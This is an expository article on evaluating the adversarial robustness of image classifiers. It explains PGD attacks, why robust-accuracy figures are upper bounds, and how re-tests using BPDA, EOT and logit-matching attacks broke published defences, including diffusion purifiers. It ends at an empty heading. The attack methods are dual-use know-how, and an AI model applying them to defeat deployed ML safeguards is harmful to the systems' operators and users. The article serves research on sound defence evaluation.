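# Making security evaluation of machine learning models faster, more reliable and easier to debug

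## What a security evaluation measures and how its result can be wrong

In a security evaluation of a machine learning model, the evaluator attacks the model and reports how often it still gives the right answer. Most of the methods were developed for classifiers, which assign inputs, such as photographs, emails or program files, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make the model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to it. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the model puts it in the wrong class.

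Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Work on attacks against deep image networks followed about ten years later, and the problem is still unsolved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an ordinary image network was right on 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0% under attack. Defences have raised accuracy under attack, but Salvatore et al. judge even the best networks to be far less robust than human vision.

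### The threat model

A threat model specifies which attacks a machine learning model is claimed to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about the reverse. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may include probabilities or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle taken from cryptography, where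 the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but not necessarily vice versa.

Capability is usually a limit on how far the attacker may move the input. An image is a list of numbers, so a change to it is too, and a norm measures the size of that change as a single number. The table shows the four common norms, applied to an example change of (3, −4, 0) to a three-value input.

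| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, −4, 0) | Typical effect on an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many values change | 2 | a few values altered, each by any amount |
| l1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 7 | a few pixels altered strongly, like salt-and-pepper noise |
| l2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 5 | a faint change spread over the whole picture |
| l-infinity | the largest single change | 4 | a faint change, with the same limit for every value |

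The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the threat model allows under the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image models, uses an l-infinity limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by up to 8.

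Real attackers are not bound by such limits. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a file as they like, as long as the file still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the norms because the limits are exact, which lets people do principled work with them, and because a model that fails this simple test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

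Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change of size up to ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve, which Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve.

They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against attack size, ε, because a single point can mislead. A classifier that is more accurate than another on clean inputs may lose accuracy faster as the attack grows, so the ranking of the two can depend on the ε chosen. The curve can also reveal a broken attack. With an l-infinity limit of half the full brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. If the measured accuracy is still high at that limit, the attack is broken. Attacks that work at one fixed ε yield one point of the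 curve per run, whereas minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, yield the whole curve in one run.

Evaluators cannot test every allowed change to an input because there are far too many. Croce and colleagues note that when a norm limits the changes, calculating the exact result is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators therefore use an attack to search for a change that makes the model fail, and report how many inputs the attack finds no such change for.

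### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the change and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker needs a loss L, a number that is large when the model does badly, and tries to solve:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid input

The basic method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The version that most image evaluations start from is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

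PGD starts at a random point inside the allowed region around the original image. The model classifies this point in one forward pass, and the attack computes the loss, usually cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each colour value were raised slightly.

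Under the l-infinity norm the attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Some values may now lie outside the limit. The projection, written Π, puts each of them back at the nearest permitted value. One full step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to the input. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original picture, ε is 8 and the step is 2, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection cuts it back to 108.

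The run ends after a set number of steps. The evaluator may then restart from another random point, and the image counts as broken if any run finds an error. Restarts let the search cover more of the input space, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that they help most against models trained for robustness.

The evaluator wants to make the model predict a wrong label, but the predicted label changes abruptly and gives the attack no useful gradient to follow. The attack therefore maximizes cross-entropy as a substitute. Raising the cross-entropy usually brings an error closer but doesn't guarantee one. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this mismatch is why PGD-type attacks tend to overestimate robustness.

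Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results support the conjecture, but they come from a handful of images and from networks without tricks that interfere with the gradient. Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, are more cautious in their guide. They write that no attack is strongest against every model, and that one that does best on one model may do much worse on another.

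### An error that runs in one direction

An adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check. When an attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and the result alone does not show which. Pintor (2023), in *Where ML Security Is Broken and How to Fix It*, compares this to looking for bugs in software, in that evaluators can refute a claim of robustness, but a failed search does not confirm it. For attacks on text classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure used.

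Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the inputs tested, provided the attack kept within ε and the model gives the same answer each time. An input is truly robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, but an attack tries only some of those changes. The measured figure therefore also counts any input that the model would misclassify only under a change the attack did not try.

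Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack. An attack makes it misclassify 380 of those 900, leaving 520, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 52%. A stronger attack then succeeds on 60 more images, and the figure drops to 46% even though the model has not changed. The new figure is a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and a third attack could lower it again.

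Giving a known attack more steps or restarts can lower a real model's measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested one network on handwritten digits using only PGD. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

Certification methods prove, for a given input, that no allowed change can cause an error. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their leaderboard because they are often far below the true figure, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. For most large networks, the only available bound is the upper bound from an attack.

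Evaluations of language models usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or goals at which the attack succeeds. The measured rate is a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve. *From Models to Services* (2026) warns that fixed sets of attacks overestimate the robustness of hosted models.

### Sampling error is a separate matter

Test images are a sample of all the images the model might receive, and a different sample would have given a slightly different percentage. The standard 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the measured share p, where n is the number of images. For a measured share of 52%, this margin is about 3 points with 1,000 images and about 10 with 100. The tests that Pintor presented used 100 images each, which is enough to show a defence falling from 95% to 1% but far too few to rank two defences 5 points apart.

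Unlike sampling error, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows, the error from a weak attack always overstates robustness and doesn't shrink with more inputs. In the example above, the first evaluator could honestly have reported 52% with an interval from 49% to 55%, and the second attack's 46% would still have fallen outside it. Testing a million images would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the same contrast in statistical terms: ordinary accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a probability, with known variance, whereas an input's survival under attack means only that nobody has found an adversarial example for it yet.

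Repeating an evaluation with the same attacks does not fix a wrong result, because it gives no evidence about what a different attack would find. Croce and colleagues evaluated a CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that run in sequence without tuning. The average was 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016, which is good evidence that others can reproduce the figure.

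### What a thorough run costs

If weak attacks flatter the model, the obvious answer is to use strong ones, and this is where the computing bill comes in. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. With 100 steps, 5 restarts and 10,000 test images, the count is

100 × 2 × 5 × 10,000 = 10,000,000 passes through the network

for one attack at one perturbation size. Ten points on the robustness curve, done the same way, take 100 million. The count assumes that every run goes to the end; an evaluator who drops each image as soon as the attack breaks it pays less, so fragile models are cheap to test and robust ones expensive.

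Security evaluations can take a long time. Croce and colleagues needed 15.1 hours on one V100 graphics processor to run AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model with 78.80% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, they considered it infeasible to test all 50,000 validation images, so they used a fixed random subset of 5,000. Black-box attacks can take even longer. Carlini and colleagues say that runs of over 100,000 queries are not unusual.

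An evaluator short of time can test fewer images or run the attack with fewer steps or restarts. Cutting steps or restarts is much more dangerous, because it raises the result by an amount that nobody can work out from the final percentage. Testing fewer images widens the confidence interval, which any reader can compute.

### Where false robustness comes from

A model can look more robust than it is if the attack stops before it converges, that is, while further steps would still find more errors. Too few iterations or a badly chosen step size can cause this. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations. If the success rate rises, the original number was too low. As a rough guide, they say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they also cite a case that took a million. The doubling test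 is useful, but it misses attacks that are stuck, because extra iterations don't raise their success rate.

A gradient attack such as PGD may get stuck because the gradients are misleading. If a defence rounds its input to a few coarse levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by another method. This problem is usually called obfuscated gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that many defences gave a false sense of robustness by making gradient attacks fail, and later failed more rigorous tests.

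An evaluation can be wrong even when the attack works correctly, because the attack may target only part of the system. A defended system may clean up inputs before they reach the classifier, or use a detector to reject suspicious ones. An attack computed on the classifier alone produces examples that the cleaning step undoes or the detector catches, so the system appears robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask that the attack have access to the full defence and use a loss function suited to it.

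Biggio and Roli describe an early case from 2013, in which Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they guessed that it failed so often because the detector was nonlinear. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers responded with an attack that followed the nonlinear model's gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

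Maura Pintor's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Cagliari treated speed, reliability and debugging as parts of one programme for repairing security evaluations. She proposed a faster minimum-norm attack that depends less on careful tuning, and a set of indicators for detecting faulty runs and finding fixes. She also gave advice on transfer attacks, which are computed on a substitute model, for targets whose gradients aren't useful.

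## Published defences that failed when they were tested again

Much of what researchers know about faulty security evaluations comes from re-testing published defences. They attack a defence again under the original paper's threat model, often using the original code. If accuracy falls far below the published figure, the first evaluation was wrong, and the successful attack usually shows why.

### Obfuscated gradients at one conference

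In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They covered all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those defences completely and one partly.

The gradients failed in three ways. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network, so the gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The chain rule then multiplies derivatives through what is effectively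 an extremely deep network, so the product shrinks towards zero or becomes very large.

### Replacing the part that has no gradient

Suppose a defence g cleans each image before the classifier f sees it, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). For a single colour value, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss L as

dL/dx = L′(g(x)) · g′(x)

If g rounds every value to the nearest tenth, g′(x) is zero almost everywhere. The product is then zero too, however steep L′ is.

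Athalye and colleagues got round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A cleaning step has to leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is that of the identity function, which is 1:

∇f(g(x)) at the current image x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at the cleaned image g(x̂)

At each step, the attacker runs the image forward through the real cleaner and classifier. The attacker then computes the gradient back through the classifier, skips the cleaner, and uses the result as the gradient for the uncleaned image. The PGD step and projection follow as before.

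Suppose an input value is 0.62, which the cleaner rounds to 0.6, and the borrowed gradient points upwards. With steps of 0.01, the first few steps don't change the classifier's input. At 0.66, the cleaned value jumps to 0.7. An attack using the true gradient, which is zero here, would still be at 0.62.

The general version, BPDA, replaces any layer that lacks useful gradients with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

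Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors built their own attack for these codes and measured 50% robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.031, roughly 8/255. Combining the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, raised this to 80%. BPDA, with a sloping ramp in place of each hard threshold, reduced robust accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination.

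Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy at the same limit, so the encoding had made the model worse. The model had trained against the inventors' weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. The original paper already contained a sign of this, because adversarial examples computed on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

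### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Another of the nine defences enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. An attack tuned to one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, looks for a change that works on average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

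∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

At every step the attacker draws k transformations, runs a forward and a backward pass for each, averages the k gradients and takes one ordinary PGD step. This multiplies the attack's computation by k. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

The paper that introduced the resizing defence reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small, fixed set of random patterns. It dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0% using expectation over transformation (EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only when the model was wrong ten times out of ten. The original attack was weaker because it had overfitted to its small set of patterns.

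Testing some defences requires both BPDA and EOT. One such defence rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean images, a process that is random and has no gradient. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the two techniques were used together. Its inventors replied that it may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact patching process. That may be true, but the claim being tested was white-box robustness. Another of the nine was a detection method, and its inventors said they had never intended it as a defence.

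Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Their attack succeeded on 45% of images. They could not reduce the robustness claimed in the two remaining papers, both of which used forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training is still the main defence that has withstood retesting. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but hard to scale to large models and of little use against threat models other than the one used in training.

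### The 2019 guide and thirteen more failures

Athalye and colleagues listed behaviours that should not occur if a gradient attack is working. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Raising ε may not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation may succeed less than 100% of the time.

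The 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist for people who design defences. The checklist includes attacking the full defence and plotting accuracy against perturbation size. It also lists a one-step attack beating a many-step one as a sign that robustness has been overestimated.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though the developers of almost all of them had already used adaptive attacks.

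The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues therefore blamed the way inventors design their evaluations. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required. Another was to maximise a loss that did not reflect whether the attack succeeded, so that even a perfect optimiser would have failed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

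Before publishing, they sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not answer.

### How one detector failed

One of the thirteen, from a paper titled *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Its inventors assumed that noise disturbs the model's scores more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary picture. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Write z(x)ᵢ for the logit of class i and y for the predicted class. The detector adds random noise δ to the image many times and computes, for every other class i,

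average of [z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ] + [z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ]

The first term, s₁, is the negative of the predicted class's average lead after noise is added. The second, s₂, is that class's lead on the submitted image. Their sum is therefore how much the noise reduces the lead on average. The detector rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class.

Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two terms separately to see why known attacks failed. The invented numbers below illustrate their reasoning for a detector with a threshold of 2.

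| Image that the model labels "dog" | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | −5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | accepted |
| Cat altered by PGD | −6 | 15 | 9 | rejected |
| Cat altered by a minimum-norm attack | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | rejected |
| Cat altered to match a real dog's logits | −5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | accepted |

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so the model ends up abnormally confident and s₂ is large. A minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can move the image back, so s₁ is large. The original evaluation also included PGD with EOT, which lowered s₁ but did not limit s₂, and few of the attacks succeeded.

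An attack that evades the detector has to produce an image about as confident and as stable under noise as an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where x′ is the altered image. The aim is to reproduce the whole list of logits that a real dog would get, so the confidence comes out normal as well.

The detector's inventors claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of its images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of passes per image caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the new objective, so that the logits also matched on average under noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary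 images.

The inventors had used the right technique for a randomised defence but with the wrong objective. Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack. The result applies to the detector when it is used with an ordinary classifier. Matching logits is much harder on an adversarially trained model, and Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to fail there.

### Defences that adapt at test time

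Some defences run an optimisation on every input before classifying it, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the added defence.

| Defence | Slowdown | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
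|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Correction of the network's activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Pre-emptive attack on all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Boost to the model's own first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised cleaning | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning in a single gradient step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
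| Cleaning guided by a detector (AID-purifier) | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Cleaning by comparison with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleaning with a generative model (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The limit was 8/255, except for the correction of activations, where it was 2/255. The 34.5% in that row comes from the re-testers' reproduction, but the original paper reported 50%.

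Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the nine defences weaken the classifier they were meant to protect. Three of those four gaps are two percentage points or less, and most of the tests used about 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defences don't help than that they do harm. Even so, a defence that adds no protection and multiplies running time by 407 is not worth using.

One cause was AutoAttack's default setting, which returns the original image when the attack fails. Several developers of defences had run AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then tested the full defence on the results. The classifiers were already fairly robust, so most of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images. On SODEF, this kind of transfer left 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images from AutoPGD, a variant of PGD, whether or not they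 had fooled the classifier, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

One defence changes the image to make the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. This could not have helped, because it leaves the prediction unchanged and only flattens the loss that attacks try to increase. Croce and colleagues attacked it with RayS, a black-box method that uses only the predicted label, and the model's accuracy under attack was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

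The original evaluation of ADP used BPDA with EOT, as the literature advised. BPDA approximates missing gradients, and it can weaken an attack when real gradients are available. Every step of ADP has a usable gradient, so the approximation was unnecessary. With the true gradient and 200 random draws per step, accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%.

Croce and colleagues added steps to the 2019 checklist for such defences. They recommend transferring high-loss images that failed as attacks as well as those that succeeded, and using black-box attacks to check that the defence beats the bare classifier. They also recommend attacking the whole system with its real gradient where possible, using BPDA only where that fails, and either averaging over randomness or fixing the random seed.

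### Diffusion purification

The same question about gradients determined whether a better-known family of defences, diffusion-based purification, held up. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. The defence adds a measured amount of random noise to the input, enough to mask an attacker's faint pattern, then removes the noise in many small steps. The classifier receives only the resulting image. DiffPure, published in 2022, made this approach popular.

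Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results usually takes more memory than a graphics processor has. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. This method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. The paper on GDMP, a similar defence, used BPDA instead.

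Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a third method, replacing the long chain of denoising steps with a shorter one that removes the same total noise and computing the exact gradient of the shorter chain. They ran PGD with EOT for 200 steps, with 20 random draws per step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Accuracy dropped from 74.38% to 46.84% for DiffPure and from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP.

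Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, which many inventors of purifiers had trusted, was much weaker against these defences than PGD with EOT. DiffPure kept an accuracy of 63.60% under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim were proposing their own purifier, which is a reason for some caution, but their figure of 33.48% for ADP is close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found independently.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests why BPDA does badly on this family. Simple filters such as blurring barely change an image, so BPDA can reasonably treat them as the identity. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation no longer fits.

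Evaluators then moved to checkpointing, which saves the intermediate images but not the calculations between them, and redoes each calculation during the backward pass. This takes more time but less memory, and should give the exact gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing with EOT and PGD instead of the adjoint method and AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) also describes the earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient, partly because Lee and Kim's shorter chain does not give the full gradient.

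In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) also found errors in the checkpointing code. A common software library rounded the time values, so the code could recompute a denoising step at a slightly different time from the original. Some implementations did not reuse the same random noise during the backward pass, which matters for guided purifiers. These purifiers steer the denoising by comparison with the original input, and the code left out the gradient that flows through this comparison. Another team's code implemented Lee and Kim's approximation incorrectly. Evaluators had also averaged over too few random draws, because standard tools process the draws one at a time.

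Not all of these are strictly bugs. Kassis and colleagues blamed "incorrect gradients" in the May 2025 version of their paper, but changed the wording to "inaccurate" in the latest version, from February 2026. With the gradients repaired, even plain AutoAttack did significantly better than earlier attacks.

Kassis and colleagues also criticise how evaluators score the attack. Purification is random, so the classifier may label the same image correctly after one purification and incorrectly after another. Most evaluators purified the final image once and recorded the outcome. The alternative is to purify it N times and count the attack as successful if any of the N results fools the classifier. If each purification independently fails with probability 0.1, 90% of images withstand one try, but only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, withstand ten.

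With both the gradients and the scoring changed, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. The drop from Lee and Kim's 46.84% can't be credited to better gradients alone, because the attacker now also gets several attempts. Whether that is fair depends on the application. A spammer can keep resending a message, but a login system may lock an attacker out. Tramèr and colleagues had already found an extreme case of this problem in a randomised classifier that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

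Researchers still disagree about the best attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all purifications is what weakens attacks, and they built one that concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reply that such attacks do worse than standard ones once the gradients are correct. They argue that the denoiser is itself a neural network, so an accurate gradient lets the attacker steer it into producing the misleading image. The misapplied approximation was in Wang and colleagues' code.

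Kassis and colleagues also propose a more robust way to use purification, by purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. This keeps partial robustness against norm-limited attacks, but they then reduce it to about 0% with smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) points out that this attack is guided by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the usual norm limit. The result is evidence that the defence is unsafe, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness within a norm limit of 8/255.

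*TARO* confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers score 0.0% under the smooth attack and presents a new purifier that holds up much better, though so far only its inventors have measured this. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how such claims tend to go wrong, citing an improved purifier that its inventors tested only against the attack that had broken the earlier one.

### A bug in one line

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini re-tested Sabre, a defence that had passed peer review at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. Sabre's published results showed clear signs that the gradients were useless to the attacker, and Carlini traced the cause to a bug in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0% without any new attack.

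The inventors responded by changing the defence and adding a component their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version, and fixing it again took a one-line change. After such a revision, the old evaluation no longer applies because, as Athalye and colleagues put it, an adaptive attack must take the new defence into account.

### Re-tests can be wrong too

Attack code also has bugs, which can make a sound defence look broken. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines predictions from one image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues reported an adaptive attack that cut the defence's accuracy to near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) then found that the attack code had accidentally made changes of about 83/255, although the limit was 8/255. According to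 the note, the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within the limit.

According to the same note, when properly limited attacks succeed against strong versions of this defence, the altered pictures often look different to people as well. Seven months later, *Keep It Real* still cited the defence as broken. An evaluator can prevent this error by measuring the largest change in every adversarial example before counting it as a success. Sharing the examples lets others make the same check, and Tramèr and colleagues offered the inventors their code or adversarial examples for that purpose.

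### How the re-testers chose their targets

None of the re-testers chose defences at random. Athalye and colleagues came closest to measuring a failure rate, because they included every eligible paper from ICLR 2018. Their count of seven out of nine is exact for that conference, but it is weak evidence about other years, work that never reached a leading conference, or commercial systems.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, and kept only one of any two they expected to fail in the same way. They fixed the list in advance and reported every result, so they did not pick the failures afterwards. But their thirteen failures out of thirteen cannot be used to estimate how many defences fail, because a defence could be chosen for looking instructive to break. Croce and colleagues chose recent test-time defences for variety, and Carlini re-tested a single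 paper whose published results already looked wrong.

The errors also occur outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes them in defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data. Researchers changed the gradients that attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Estimating the failure rate of published defences would require re-testing a random sample of them, which nobody has yet done.

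## Tests in which the right answer is known

A re-test can show that a robustness figure was too high only if someone has found a better attack, and it can't show how far a figure that holds up is from the true value. To measure that gap, an evaluator needs a case where the right answer is known without an attack. For small networks, software can calculate the answer exactly. For larger ones, the evaluator can modify the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

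### Turning a network into linear constraints

Exact calculation suits networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function has a kink at zero, but almost everything else in the problem is linear. An l-infinity limit keeps each pixel between two fixed values, and a misclassification means some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one.

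Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handle the kink with an on/off variable a. Write v for the sum that enters a unit and w for the value that leaves it, and suppose v always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The unit is then equivalent to

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·a, w ≤ v − l·(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

If a = 0, the constraints w ≥ 0 and w ≤ u·a force w to be zero, and w ≥ v then requires v ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last constraint becomes w ≤ v, which together with w ≥ v gives w = v.

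Once every on/off variable has a value, the remaining problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A solver searches over the on/off choices until it finds an allowed change that causes an error or proves that none exists. Researchers call a verifier complete if it always reaches one of these two answers, given enough time.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that verifying a network with n ReLUs can require solving up to 2ⁿ separate linear problems, because each ReLU can be either active or inactive. They verified properties of prototype networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so the worst case was about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems.

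In practice, most ReLUs need no variable if the image can change only slightly, because they stay on or stay off whatever the change. Tjeng and colleagues first estimate each ReLU's range with fast but rough interval arithmetic, then calculate a tighter range only if it could show that the ReLU stays on or stays off. In one handwritten-digit network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 remained undecided at an l-infinity limit of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

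The training method can affect verification time more than the size of the network does. One network, trained to optimise a provable bound on its errors, took 46 seconds per image to verify. An adversarially trained network a tenth of the size took 136 seconds and left 546 units undecided.

### Why no method is fast on every network

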